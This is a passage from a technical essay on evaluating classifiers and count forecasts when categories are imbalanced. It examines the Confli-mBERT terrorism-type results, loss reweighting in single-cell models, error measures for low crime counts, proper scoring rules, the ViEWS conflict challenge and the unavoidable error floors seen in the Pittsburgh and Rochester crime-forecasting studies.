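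The rare types account for 371 of the roughly 2,980 extra errors, or 12%. That is seven times their share of the labels, but the frequent types account for the other 88%.

A stricter test does not depend on how the errors are spread over incidents. Confli-mBERT made 828 errors on rare types. Correcting all of them would change at most 828 incidents from wrong to right and raise its accuracy to at most 77.7%. ConfliBERT would still be 1.7 points ahead, even with its own errors on rare types uncorrected. The frequent types must therefore explain a large part of the gap, and probably most of it.

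The main cause is false labels for armed assault. The study's confusion table shows that Confli-mBERT labeled 490 more assassinations, 317 more bombings and 534 more kidnappings as armed assaults than ConfliBERT did, but 66 fewer incidents of unknown type, for a net increase of 1,275 false labels. The paper's text gives different numbers for some of these, but the table agrees with the F1 scores and counts of correct labels, which imply between 1,000 and 1,600 extra false labels.

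This can happen even when a category's F1 looks excellent, as it does for kidnapping. Confli-mBERT missed only 280 kidnappings but labelled 641 kidnappings as armed assaults, so at least 361 must have received both labels. Each of these counts as correct in the F1 for kidnapping, as a false label in the F1 for armed assault, and as a wrong incident in the accuracy figure. More than a thousand extra false labels lower the F1 for armed assault by only 0.02, partly because the type is so common and partly because Confli-mBERT also found 394 more of the real armed assaults. An F1 difference of 0.02 on a type with 10,365 labels can represent many more errors than a difference of 0.33 on a type with 154.

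Assassination makes up 7.4% of the labels, and Confli-mBERT also missed 483 more assassinations than ConfliBERT. That is more than twice its 191 extra misses on the three rare types combined.

The F1 scores therefore understate the difference between Confli-mBERT and ConfliBERT on frequent types. Meher's advice that Confli-mBERT is adequate for research on common attack types holds for bombings, but someone studying trends in armed assault would have counts that are too high by about 1,600, or 16%, compared with almost no excess for ConfliBERT. Some of the gap between the models could also come from differences in how the two teams prepared the data, because Meher took ConfliBERT's results from earlier publications and did not rerun the model.

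### What reweighting does

Training adjusts a model to minimize its loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct label. Ordinary loss functions count each case equally, so rare categories have little influence on training, just as they have little influence on accuracy. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss on rare categories by a weight, often the inverse of the category's frequency.

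*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* tested this on the three cell-sorting models and three data sets described earlier. The researchers trained each model on each data set with six loss functions and three random starts, for a total of 162 runs. With the ordinary loss, cross-entropy, macro F1 was below accuracy but above recall on the rare cell types in all nine combinations of model and data set. It falls between the two because it includes the common types, which the models sort well. An average that weights every category equally can therefore still overstate a model's performance on the rare ones.

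The table gives averages over the three models for four of the six losses. The class-balanced loss refines inverse-frequency weighting so that the weight stops falling once a category is large. Logit adjustment corrects the model's scores for how common each category is.

| Training loss | Multiple sclerosis: macro F1 | Rare recall | Zheng68K (blood): macro F1 | Rare recall | Pancreas: macro F1 | Rare recall |
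|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.656 | 0.596 | 0.711 | 0.610 | 0.794 | 0.710 |
| Inverse frequency | 0.721 | 0.687 | 0.704 | 0.634 | 0.816 | 0.772 |
| Class-balanced | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.708 | 0.649 | 0.816 | 0.746 |
| Logit adjustment | 0.650 | 0.632 | 0.704 | 0.685 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

All of these alternatives raised recall on rare types in every data set, but their effects on precision differed. The class-balanced loss raised rare-type recall by 5.4 points on average and precision by 3.1 points, so it found more rare cells without more false alarms per correct detection. Logit adjustment had the lowest rare-type precision of the six losses, and its macro F1 was below that of cross-entropy in all three data sets. It mostly made the models assign rare labels more often, much as Model 2 did. Results on common cell types hardly changed with any loss, and training took at most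 3.2% longer. Reweighting did not improve macro F1 on the blood cells.

The averages hide large effects on single cell types. Two of the three models had an F1 of zero on microglia, immune cells in the brain, when trained with cross-entropy. With inverse-frequency or class-balanced weights, one of them, Geneformer, reached 0.84 to 0.87, while the other improved less consistently.

According to *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, the gain depends on how many training cells a type has, rather than on its share of the data. Types with fewer cells gained more, with a correlation of −0.77 over 19 rare types. I expect the method alone produces part of that correlation. The paper measures the gain as the best test score among the six losses minus the cross-entropy score, so it can never be negative and will tend to be largest in the smallest types, where scores fluctuate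 most. The correlation also excludes four types that no loss could rescue, and including them weakens it to −0.53.

Two of those four types, from the multiple sclerosis data, had only three training cells each. The best-known of the three models, scGPT, found 9 of their 116 test cells when trained with cross-entropy and 7 when trained with a loss designed to favour rare types. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal representations of the cells, and it did better than the trained models. They concluded that the loss functions had failed to use information in the representations. But they fitted this classifier on four-fifths of the test cells at a time, which gave it about 27 examples of one type and 66 of the other, instead of three of each. Its results show that the representations separate these cells to some degree, but not that any loss would have found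 the boundary from three examples.

### Weights of up to 278 in the terrorism study

Meher describes much heavier weights. Each attack type's weight is the total number of training incidents divided by one more than the number of that type. Bombings get a weight of 2, and hijackings, with 613 training incidents, get 278. Performance on the rare types was still poor, so Meher concludes that the cause is a shortage of data, which weighting cannot overcome.

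There are good reasons to doubt this. ConfliBERT was trained on the same years of the same database and reached F1 scores of 0.49 to 0.70 on the rare types, so a few hundred examples are evidently enough for much better results. Confli-mBERT also doesn't behave like a model trained with such weights. If the loss weights a missed hijacking w times as heavily as a false alarm, it is smallest when the model predicts "hijacking" for every incident with a probability above 1 / (1 + w). With a weight of 278, that threshold is 0.36%, the share of hijackings in the training data. A model trained this way should raise many false alarms and miss few hijackings, but Confli-mBERT predicted "hijacking" only about 60 times when there were 154 real hijackings.

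The most likely explanation is that the weights never took effect. The model's public description, Hugging Face's *Confli-mBERT*, lists the same training losses as the paper, so both describe the same training run. It lists the same loss function but no weights, and a final validation loss of 0.108. A missed label adds at least 0.69 times its weight to the total loss, because the model must have given it a probability below one half. With the paper's weights, misses on the three rare types alone would bring the average test loss to at least 0.21. Meher also lists class-weighted losses among the techniques that might still narrow the gap, which makes little sense if the model already used one.

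As a second remedy, the paper suggests lowering the probability at which the model assigns a rare label. Its evidence is that Confli-mBERT's AUC on the rare types is moderate (0.63 for hijackings) even though F1 is low. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen hijacking a higher score than a randomly chosen other incident, so it should not depend on any cut-off. But for all three rare types, the reported AUC is within 0.001 of the binary balanced accuracy at the existing cut-off, which is the mean of recall and the share of other incidents correctly left out. For hijackings, these are 0.260 and 0.999, which average 0.63. Computing AUC from the final yes-or-no answers instead of the probabilities gives the same value, which does not show how the model would perform at another cut-off.

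So neither reweighting nor a lower cut-off has had a fair test on these data. A proper test would take little computing time, since Meher puts the training time at about four hours on a single graphics processor.

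## Measuring error in forecasts of counts

Accuracy and F1 are measures for predicted labels. For counts, forecasters measure how far the forecast is from the actual number, which they can do in several ways. The choice of measure determines which crimes weigh most in an average and, when counts are low, which forecast scores best.

### Five measures applied to one month

Let y be the actual count and f the forecast. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, list the first four of these measures among the common ones:

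- **Mean absolute error (MAE):** the average of |y − f|.
- **Root mean squared error (RMSE):** the square root of the average of (y − f)².
- **Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE):** the average of |y − f| / y.
- **Scaled error:** |y − f| divided by the average error of a naive forecast on the same series. The naive forecast is usually "same as last month", and its average error comes from the training data.
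- **Log error:** the absolute difference between ln(1 + y) and ln(1 + f). Adding 1 gives a count of zero a logarithm.

The table applies these measures to the invented month of crime counts from the first section. For the scaled errors, suppose that in earlier data the counts changed from one month to the next by an average of 50 thefts, 25 assaults, 8 robberies and 2 homicides.

| Crime | Actual | Forecast | Absolute | Squared | Percentage | Scaled | Log |
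|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1,000 | 960 | 40 | 1,600 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Assault | 400 | 384 | 16 | 256 | 4% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Robbery | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 20% | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Homicide | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 100% | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| Average | | | 17.5 | 493 | 32% | 1.17 | 0.22 |
| Theft's share of the total | | | 57% | 81% | 3% | 17% | 5% |
| Homicide's share of the total | | | 6% | 1% | 78% | 43% | 66% |

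The RMSE is the square root of 493, or 22.2, and it reflects little except the error on theft. A perfect homicide forecast would lower it only to 22.1. Percentage and log errors instead mostly reflect rare crimes such as homicide. Scaled errors weight the categories more evenly, because the month-to-month variation in a series grows more slowly than its average count. The city has 250 times as many thefts as homicides, but its theft count varies only 25 times as much.

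Real data can be far more uneven than this. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which presents a model for forecasting conflict deaths, gives the totals for its test period, August 2024 to July 2025. Only 77 countries, or 40%, had any conflict deaths, while Ukraine had 57,166 and Israel (including Palestine) had 17,427. A forecast that was 10% off for Ukraine would be wrong by more than 5,700 deaths, so an average of raw errors over all countries would depend mostly on a few wars. Log errors remove this imbalance but may overcorrect, because forecasting half of Ukraine's deaths adds the same log error as forecasting one death in a country where three occurred.

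### What goes wrong at low counts

Suppose a police district averages 0.5 homicides a month, and the homicides happen independently at a constant rate, so the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution. The chance of no homicides in a given month is then 61%, of one 30%, of two 8%, and of three or more about 1%.

MAPE is undefined in most of these months because it divides by an actual count of zero. Analysts sometimes drop such months and average over the rest, which removes every month in which a forecast of one homicide was a false alarm. Among the remaining months, always forecasting 1 has a MAPE of 12%, while forecasting the true average of 0.5 has a MAPE of 56%. The best-scoring forecast is therefore twice the true rate. For a district averaging four homicides, MAPE instead favors forecasts that are too low, because their error can't exceed 100%, while the error of a forecast that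 is too high has no limit. The forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is 3.

MAE is always defined, but it can be lower for a forecast of zero than for the true average. In the first district, always forecasting zero gives an expected MAE of 0.50, while forecasting the true average of 0.5 gives 0.61. This happens because the median minimises expected absolute error, and the median here is zero. Expected squared error is lowest at the mean, and is 0.50 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.75 for a forecast of zero.

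*Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016), a talk on retail forecasting, illustrates this with three Poisson series that average 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 events. A forecast of zero minimises the expected MAE for all three, although the last averages twelve times as many events as the first. The same is true of any Poisson count with a mean below about 0.69. A city with 20 districts like the one above should expect ten homicides a month, but the district forecasts with the lowest expected MAE would add up to zero.

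Scaling absolute errors does not help, because it only divides the MAE by a constant. For the district averaging 0.5 homicides, that constant is 0.67, the expected error of forecasting "same as last month". Always forecasting zero then has a scaled error of 0.74, still lower than the 0.90 for forecasting the true average. In very rare categories, the constant can also be close to zero. If a district had two isolated homicides in 60 months, forecasting "same as last month" was off by one homicide in 4 of the 59 month-to-month comparisons, an average error of 0.07. One unexpected homicide in the test data then gives a scaled error of almost 15. If the training data contain no homicides, the constant is zero and the scaled error is undefined.

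Taking logs also lowers the best forecast, because it shrinks the rare high counts more than the low ones. The 1 added to each count before taking the log is arbitrary too, and it matters most near zero. If the forecast is 0.5 and nothing happens, the log error is 0.41, but adding 0.1 instead of 1 would make it 1.79. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, who run a competition for forecasting conflict deaths, scored an earlier round on log counts and then abandoned them, partly for this reason (*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, 2024). They also hoped that raw counts would reward models "willing to inch up away from 0".

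The table gives the forecast that minimises each measure when the true average is known exactly.

| Measure | Best forecast, true average 0.5 | Best forecast, true average 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.5 | 4 |
| Absolute error (raw, scaled or log) | 0 | 4 |
| Percentage error, months with zero dropped | 1 | 3 |
| Squared error on log counts | 0.37 | 3.6 |

All four forecasts for the quieter district come from the same knowledge of it. Zero is a sensible forecast of the median count, and 0.5 is the mean. Problems arise when a forecaster reports one and an evaluator scores it as the other. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (Held and Meyer, 2018), a chapter on epidemics, cites a simulation in which Tilmann Gneiting compared a constant forecast with the mean forecasts of a well-specified model. The constant forecast had lower absolute and percentage error.

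The review by Petropoulos and colleagues contains conflicting advice on using several error measures. In the section on benchmarking, Anastasios Panagiotelis recommends a diverse set. Kolassa, who wrote the next section, argues that it usually makes no sense to score one point forecast with several measures, since each has a different best forecast. Kolassa's argument is stronger at low counts, where the best forecasts are far apart. At high counts they are nearly the same, so several measures can help show which categories a model handles badly. Where only MAE is available, Kolassa recommends in a talk reporting the bias as well. For the city with 20 districts, the bias would show that the forecasts fall short by ten homicides a month.

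### Giving a probability for every count

A forecaster can give a probability for every possible count, such as 61% for no homicides, 30% for one and 8% for two, instead of choosing a single number such as 0, 0.5 or 1. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, argues that probability forecasts have become necessary because companies now store sales by product, store and day, and so forecast series with lower and lower counts.

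The talk compares a Poisson and a negative binomial distribution, both with an average of 0.4 sales. The negative binomial allows more variation. Both have a median of 0, so no point measure can distinguish them. But the chance of selling more than three items is 0.08% under the Poisson and 2.6% under the negative binomial, which matters when deciding how much stock to keep. Conflict forecasters face a more serious version of this problem. An average of 1.2 deaths could mean that one or two people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1% chance of 120 deaths.

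Kolassa also tested three ways of producing such distributions on 1,000 daily sales series from each of two European retailers. The Poisson model was clearly the worst, because real sales varied more than it allowed. All three methods underestimated the probability of high sales.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of a homicide this month, and the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Stating 30% has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Stating 0% has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by lying. The Brier score squares the gap, which gives the honest forecast the lower expected penalty, 0.21 compared with 0.30.

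A scoring rule is proper if no forecaster can expect to improve their score by stating probabilities they do not believe. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024) define this formally in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*. If Q is the true distribution, the expected penalty for forecasting Q must be no higher than for forecasting any other distribution P. The rule is strictly proper if Q is the only forecast with the lowest expected penalty.

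Czado, Gneiting and Held discussed several proper rules for counts in a 2009 paper, and Probst and Liboschik, in *scoring {tscount}*, document free software that computes them. Three are common:

- **Logarithmic score:** −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to the count that occurred.
- **Ranked probability score:** for each count k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, take the forecast probability of k or fewer events, subtract 1 if the actual count was k or fewer, and square the result. The score is the sum of these squares.
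- **Dawid–Sebastiani score:** (y − μ)² / σ² + 2 ln σ, where μ is the mean of the forecast distribution and σ its standard deviation.

Lower is better for all three. Suppose the forecast is the Poisson distribution with mean 0.5, and one homicide occurs. The logarithmic score is −ln(0.303) = 1.19. For the ranked probability score, the forecast probabilities of at most 0, 1 and 2 homicides are 0.607, 0.910 and 0.986. The outcome was above 0 and no higher than 1, so the score is

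0.607² + (0.910 − 1)² + (0.986 − 1)² = 0.368 + 0.008 + 0.000 = 0.38

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the Dawid–Sebastiani score is 0.5² / 0.5 + ln(0.5) = −0.19. A negative value has no special meaning.

Over many months in the same district, three different forecasts would have these average scores:

| Forecast | Logarithmic | Ranked probability | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|
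| Certainly zero | infinite | 0.50 | undefined |
| Poisson, mean 0.5 (the truth) | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Poisson, mean 1 | 1.08 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

The true distribution has the best average on every score, so the always-zero forecast loses the advantage it has under MAE. The ranked probability score is especially easy to compare with MAE because it equals the absolute error when a forecast gives one number with certainty. A forecast of "certainly zero" therefore scores 0.50 on both.

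The logarithmic score is the harshest. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that assigns zero probability to a count that then occurs, and good forecasts elsewhere cannot offset it. The Dawid–Sebastiani score needs only the forecast's mean and variance, which is convenient when a model doesn't provide the whole distribution.

### Proper scores still weight the categories

A proper score gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs, but it doesn't determine how to weigh errors on thefts against errors on homicides. The ranked probability score is in units of events, so common categories still dominate its average. Even a forecast that gives the true distribution has an expected score of about 18 for a Poisson count averaging 1,000, compared with 1.1 for one averaging 4. In *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) make the related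 point that it is hard to tell from an MAE alone how much of it is unavoidable noise. The next section covers this problem.

The logarithmic score spreads penalties more evenly across categories than percentage error does. Suppose each forecast f in the invented month is the mean of a Poisson distribution. If the actual count is y, the forecast scores worse than a Poisson forecast with mean y by y ln(y / f) − y + f. This penalty is 0.82 for theft, 0.33 for assault, 1.16 for robbery and 1.23 for homicide. Homicide accounts for 35% of the total and theft for 23%, compared with 78% and 3% for percentage errors. The penalty depends on how unusual the actual count was under the forecast, and a Poisson forecast allows for much more variation in the theft count than in the homicide count.

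Two equally valid scores can disagree about which model is best. Brehmer and colleagues scored five models that forecast the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in Italy over the next seven days. The forecasts covered 8,993 map cells on 5,514 days, and almost all the actual counts were zero. A model called LM had the lowest squared error, 0.8407 against 0.8421 for LRWA, a weighted average of three models. On the Poisson version of the logarithmic score, LRWA scored better than LM, 2.69 to 2.71. The other three models ranked in the same order on both scores.

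The two scores disagree because they emphasise different levels of risk. Both are lowest on average when the forecast equals the true mean, and Brehmer and colleagues show that such scores are weighted averages over decision thresholds. A decision threshold is the expected number of events at which someone would take precautions. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while the Poisson score weights each by one divided by the threshold, so it puts far more emphasis on distinguishing very low risks from slightly higher ones. Since useful thresholds for damaging earthquakes are very small, the Poisson score seems the better guide there.

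A model can also have good point forecasts and poor probabilities. Held and Meyer forecast weekly cases of flu-like illness in Switzerland up to 30 weeks ahead. The glarma model had the lowest RMSE, 5,558 compared with 6,527 for a simple historical average. But it had the worst Dawid–Sebastiani score, 19.61 compared with 15.99 for the historical average, because its forecast distributions were much too wide.

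### Baselines when most counts are zero

In the M5 competition of 2020, teams forecast daily sales of Walmart products for 28 days. Many products sell nothing on most days, so the organisers used squared rather than absolute errors. They divided each series' mean squared error by the mean squared day-to-day change in its past sales and took the square root. They then averaged the results, weighting each series by its recent revenue.

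Squaring the errors removes the advantage of forecasting zero, and scaling them makes fast and slow sellers comparable, but weighting by revenue undoes much of the scaling. In the invented crime month, the plain average of the scaled errors is 1.17, worse than the naive forecast's usual error. Weighting by the number of crimes lowers the average to 0.77, which looks better than the naive forecast, and cuts homicide's share of the total from 43% to 1%. Revenue is a reasonable weight for a retailer, whose losses depend on it, but the number of crimes is a much worse guide to harm.

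In the ViEWS challenge, 13 teams submitted 24 contributions that forecast monthly deaths in armed conflicts involving a state. One part covered every country, and the other covered map cells about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East. Hegre and colleagues report that 87% of the monthly counts for countries and 99% of those for cells are zero. Teams submitted up to 1,000 draws from their forecast distribution for each place and month. They did this for each year from 2018 to 2023 and for July 2024 to June 2025. The main measure is the ranked probability score. In an earlier round, where teams forecast the change in deaths, most models did worse than a forecast of no change.

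The organisers also scored some simple baselines for 2018 to 2023. For the logarithmic score, they sorted deaths into eleven bands and added one artificial draw to each band so that no forecast would get an infinite penalty.

| Baseline | Countries: ranked probability | Countries: logarithmic | Cells: ranked probability | Cells: logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero deaths everywhere | 56.84 | 1.59 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
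| Same as the latest known month | 158.16 | 1.14 | 2.15 | 0.13 |
| The same place's past 12 months, as a distribution | 49.36 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Past 12 months of the cell and its neighbours | | | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Random draws from 20 years of data for all places | 56.17 | 1.14 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

A forecast of zero deaths everywhere has a ranked probability score equal to the average number of deaths per country and month. That score rose from 23 in 2019 to 121 in 2022, during the wars in Ukraine and Ethiopia, although the forecast was the same. Scores from different years are therefore hard to compare, and evaluators have to compare a model with baselines on the same months.

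For countries, a distribution made from the past 12 months beats a forecast of zero everywhere by 13% on the ranked probability score and by 59% on the logarithmic score. The 13% gain depends mainly on a few large wars that neither baseline could predict. In 2022 the 12-month baseline scored slightly worse than the zero forecast, 124.0 against 121.0. The logarithmic score counts every country about equally, so forecasts score better on it if they distinguish places with some violence from places with none.

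Repeating the latest known month did far worse in 2023 than forecasting zero. It carried the deaths of October 2022 forward through the whole year and scored 679, against 54 for the zero forecast.

A forecast of zero deaths everywhere is even harder to beat at the level of map cells. Hegre and colleagues describe the baseline that includes neighbouring cells as considerably better than the zero forecast, but the two have the same score to two decimals on the main measure, the ranked probability score. The neighbouring-cell baseline is better only on the other measures. A model could be much better than the zero forecast at identifying dangerous places and still have almost the same ranked probability score.

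### Pooled and split errors in crime forecasts

Crime researchers also have to combine very different series. Zens, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Low-rank bilinear autoregressive models for three-way criminal activity tensors*, modelled monthly police reports in Chicago for 28 crime types in 22 districts, or 616 series. They wanted a model that shows how crime types and districts affect each other without being less accurate than black-box methods. They trained it on 204 months, forecast the next month, and repeated this 24 times, for 14,784 forecasts.

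All the scores use log counts. The new model had an MAE of 0.269, compared with 0.267 for a version with more parameters and 0.270 for random forests, so it achieves its aim on average. That error corresponds to being wrong by a factor of about 1.3, but the average doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in arson, homicide or theft.

Zens and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.975 between forecasts and actual log counts, but this is weak evidence of skill. Theft is far more common than arson in every month, so a forecast that repeated each series' long-run average would probably have a high correlation too. The comparison includes no simple baseline that would show how much of the 0.975 comes from the differences between series. Held and Meyer also warn that forecasts can be perfectly correlated with actual counts even if they are always twice as high.

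In *Spatio-Temporal Low Count Processes with Application to Violent Crime Events*, Aldor-Noiman, Brown and colleagues (2013) forecast weekly violent crimes in the 188 census tracts of Washington, D.C., where most weekly counts are zero and the highest is 11. Their model groups tracts with similar rates, even if they are far apart, so that estimates for tracts with little data also draw on data from others. They trained it on data from 2001 to 2007 and tested it on the first week of each month in 2008. They compared it with each tract's historical average and with a time-series model fitted by least squares to each tract separately. The table splits the RMSE by the last count before the forecast.

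| Last observed count | Share of cases | Historical average | Separate model for each tract | Grouped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 23.4% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 11.6% | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 1.47 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.16 |

Aldor-Noiman and colleagues conclude that their grouped model forecasts better than the other methods after counts of 0 to 2 and about as well after counts of 3 and 4. They expected this, because the model pulls every tract's estimate towards a shared average, which helps with common low counts and can hurt with rare high ones. In their table, however, the grouped model has the lowest error in every row, and the ties reflect how few cases there are after counts of 3 and 4, roughly 90 and 45. After a count of 3, its lead over the historical average is still several standard errors. After a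 count of 1, its lead over the separate models is only 0.03, less than the standard error of 0.04 for the separate models alone. A test on the paired errors would be more informative, since all three methods forecast the same weeks.

Splitting forecast errors by the last observed count is sound because the forecaster knows that count in advance. It would be misleading to split them by the outcome, because scoring only the weeks with many crimes would favour a model that always forecasts many, just as dropping the months with no homicides favours always forecasting one.

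The rows also show that the paper's overall RMSE of 0.72 for the grouped model is wrong. It is slightly lower than the model's error in any row, so it cannot be an average of them. Combining the rows by their share of cases gives about 0.83, against 0.88 for the separate models. This is an improvement of about 6%, while the paper's overall figures imply 22%.

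## How much error is unavoidable when counts are small

A forecaster who knows a district's true crime rate will still get most months wrong, because the number of crimes varies by chance. For rare crimes this variation is large compared with the count, so even a perfect model has a high percentage error. Evaluators can estimate this lowest attainable error, or floor, from the average count. Comparing a model's error with the floor helps show whether a bad score on a rare category means a bad model.

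### Deriving the floor

Suppose crimes happen independently at a constant rate, averaging λ a month, so that the monthly count X follows a Poisson distribution. A forecaster who knows the rate forecasts λ, and the expected error is the average of |X − λ|. Deviations above and below the average balance, so it is enough to add up the ones above and double the result:

E|X − λ| = 2 × the sum of (k − λ) × P(k) over all counts k above λ

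Here P(k) is the probability of exactly k crimes. For a Poisson distribution, λ × P(k) = (k + 1) × P(k + 1), so each term equals k × P(k) − (k + 1) × P(k + 1). When the terms are added, everything cancels except the first part of the first term. If λ is a whole number, this leaves

E|X − λ| = 2λ × P(λ)

For a city that averages four homicides a month, the probability of exactly four in a given month, P(4), is 0.195. The expected error is therefore 2 × 4 × 0.195, or 1.56 homicides, which is 39% of the average.

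For larger averages the Poisson distribution looks like a bell curve with variance λ, and the height of that curve at its peak is 1 / √(2πλ). Substituting this for P(λ) gives

expected error ≈ √(2λ/π) ≈ 0.8 × √λ

relative error ≈ 0.8 / √λ

The error therefore grows with the count, but more slowly. Quadrupling the number of crimes doubles the absolute error and halves the relative error. *The mean absolute deviation of the classical discrete distributions* (Elezović, 2026) gives the exact formula for any average and uses the same cancellation for three other distributions.

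When λ is a whole number, it is also the median, so no other forecast has a lower expected absolute error. Otherwise, forecasting the median gives a slightly lower expected error than forecasting λ.

### Why real crimes have a higher floor

Real crimes cluster. One burglar may break into ten houses in a week, and one gang shooting may provoke another. Monthly counts then vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, and forecasters often use the negative binomial distribution instead. Huang (2026), in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, uses it for weekly cases of disease. With an average of μ, its variance is μ + μ²/r, where a smaller r means more clustering. The relative error becomes

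relative error ≈ 0.8 × √(1/μ + 1/r)

The 1/μ part shrinks as crimes become more common, but the 1/r part does not. The table gives the unavoidable error for independent crimes and for clustered crimes, using r = 30 as an illustration.

| Average per month | Independent crimes | Clustered crimes (r = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 17% |
| 30 | 15% | 21% |
| 25 | 16% | 22% |
| 14 | 21% | 26% |
| 10 | 25% | 29% |
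| 3 | 45% | 47% |
| 1 | 74% | 75% |

This amount of clustering doubles the floor for a crime that happens 100 times a month but hardly changes it for one that happens three times. The Poisson floor is therefore a good guide for most rare categories, but not for very bursty ones. With r = 1, the floor for a crime that happens three times a month is 84%.

Clustering raises the minimum error only if the forecaster can't predict the clustering. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) estimates that daily crime counts in Chicago stay correlated for about 15 days, and a forecaster can use that correlation to predict tomorrow's count. It also reports that the variance of crime counts across the city's 50 wards is 1,265 times the mean, whereas the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. But much of that excess must come from lasting differences in crime between wards, which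 a forecaster already knows, so the ratio is a poor measure of unavoidable error.

The lowest expected MAPE is slightly higher than the percentages in the table because MAPE divides by the actual count, which is sometimes very low. For independent crimes averaging 10 a month, it is 29%, and a forecaster has to predict 9 rather than 10 to reach it. At 25 a month, it is about one percentage point above the table's figure.

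### The Pittsburgh and Rochester studies

Gorr, Olligschlaeger and Thompson (2000), in *Assessment of Crime Forecasting Accuracy for Deployment of Police*, tested how small an area could be for crime forecasts to still be useful to police, starting with Pittsburgh's six precincts. They found that accuracy depended mainly on the average count, and that a precinct needed about 30 or more crimes of a given type each month for an error of 20% or less.

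Gorr and Olligschlaeger (2002) describe the experiment in more detail in *Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*. They used data from 1990 to 1998 on simple assault, aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and drug calls. To forecast each of the 36 months from January 1996, they fitted every method to the previous five years, then recorded the error. They then tried to explain the errors by precinct, crime type, trend, seasonality and average count. Only the average count (entered as its inverse) and an adjustment for simple assaults were statistically significant.

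Cohen and Gorr (2005), in *Development of Crime Forecasting and Mapping Systems for Use by Police*, extended the work to 2001 and added Rochester, New York, with data from 1991. They compared 15 methods:

- four naive forecasts, including "same as last month" and "same month last year", which police departments commonly used to judge performance
- seven versions of exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past months in which recent months count most
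- four models that use minor offences and emergency calls as early signs of serious crime

They made 84 monthly forecasts for each area in Pittsburgh and 72 for each in Rochester, using precincts, car beats (patrol districts), groups of beats and census tracts as the areas. They say acceptable accuracy requires around 25 crimes a month, but elsewhere in the same work they give a range of 25 to 35.

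The floor leaves little room for better methods to improve on this rule. At 30 independent crimes a month, a forecaster who knew the true rate would still be about 15% off on average, so a better method could remove at most about a quarter of a 20% error. If the crimes clustered as in the table's last column, the floor would be 21%, and a better method could not reduce the error at all. The average error alone can't show whether the crimes were independent or clustered.

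The rule also depends on the choice of 20%, for which Cohen and Gorr say they had "no firm basis". Gorr and Olligschlaeger describe a "knee of the curve" at about 30 crimes, below which errors rise quickly, but the formula has no such point. If crimes are independent, a perfect forecaster needs an average of 16 crimes a month to get the error down to 20%, 28 for 15% and 64 for 10%.

### Error in larger and smaller areas

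Cohen and Gorr reported MAPE only for high-crime areas, meaning the top half of precincts and the top quarter of beats and grouped beats. The table shows the lowest MAPE for serious property crime, which combines burglary, larceny, motor vehicle theft and robbery. The average counts cover all areas in each city over the whole period, and the floors are calculated assuming that crimes occur independently.

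| Areas | Average count per month | Floor | Best MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh: 6 precincts | 298 | 5% | 9.4% |
| Pittsburgh: 15 grouped beats | 119 | 7% | 14.0% |
| Pittsburgh: 42 car beats | 43 | 12% | 18.2% |
| Rochester: 7 precincts | 244 | 5% | 10.5% |
| Rochester: 18 grouped beats | 95 | 8% | 13.5% |
| Rochester: 38 car beats | 45 | 12% | 19.1% |

The floors are approximate. The high-crime areas had more crimes than these averages, which lowers their floors, but crime was lower in the forecast years than in the early 1990s.

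The precinct forecasts have half the MAPE of the car beat forecasts, mainly because precinct counts are larger. But the car beat forecasts come closer to the floor, with a best error of about one and a half times the floor, compared with about twice the floor for the precinct forecasts.

The floor also explains why forecasts for some individual crimes were so inaccurate. Rochester's average car beat had 10 burglaries a month, which puts the floor at 25%, so no model could have reached a 20% MAPE there. Only about a quarter of the monthly beat counts reached 13 burglaries, and even at that count the floor is 22%. Cohen and Gorr found that only two large aggregates achieved 20% at the car-beat level.

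Forecast error for arson and shots-fired calls did not fall even to 25% in either city for any size of area. Cohen and Gorr say the volumes were too low. That must be right for arson, since their published averages imply only about one case every two months in a typical Pittsburgh car beat. But low volume doesn't explain the error for Pittsburgh's shots-fired calls, which averaged 6.6 a month per beat, or about 46 per precinct. The error floor at 46 calls is 12%, and forecasts of disorderly conduct met an error threshold in the same precincts with only about 36 cases. Clustering is a more likely explanation, because one beat had 69 shots-fired calls in a single month, about ten times the average.

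### Comparing a model with the floor and a naive forecast

A high percentage error on a rare category does not by itself mean that a model is bad. To judge whether the model is at fault, an evaluator can compare its error with both the minimum unavoidable error and the error of a simple forecast for the same months.

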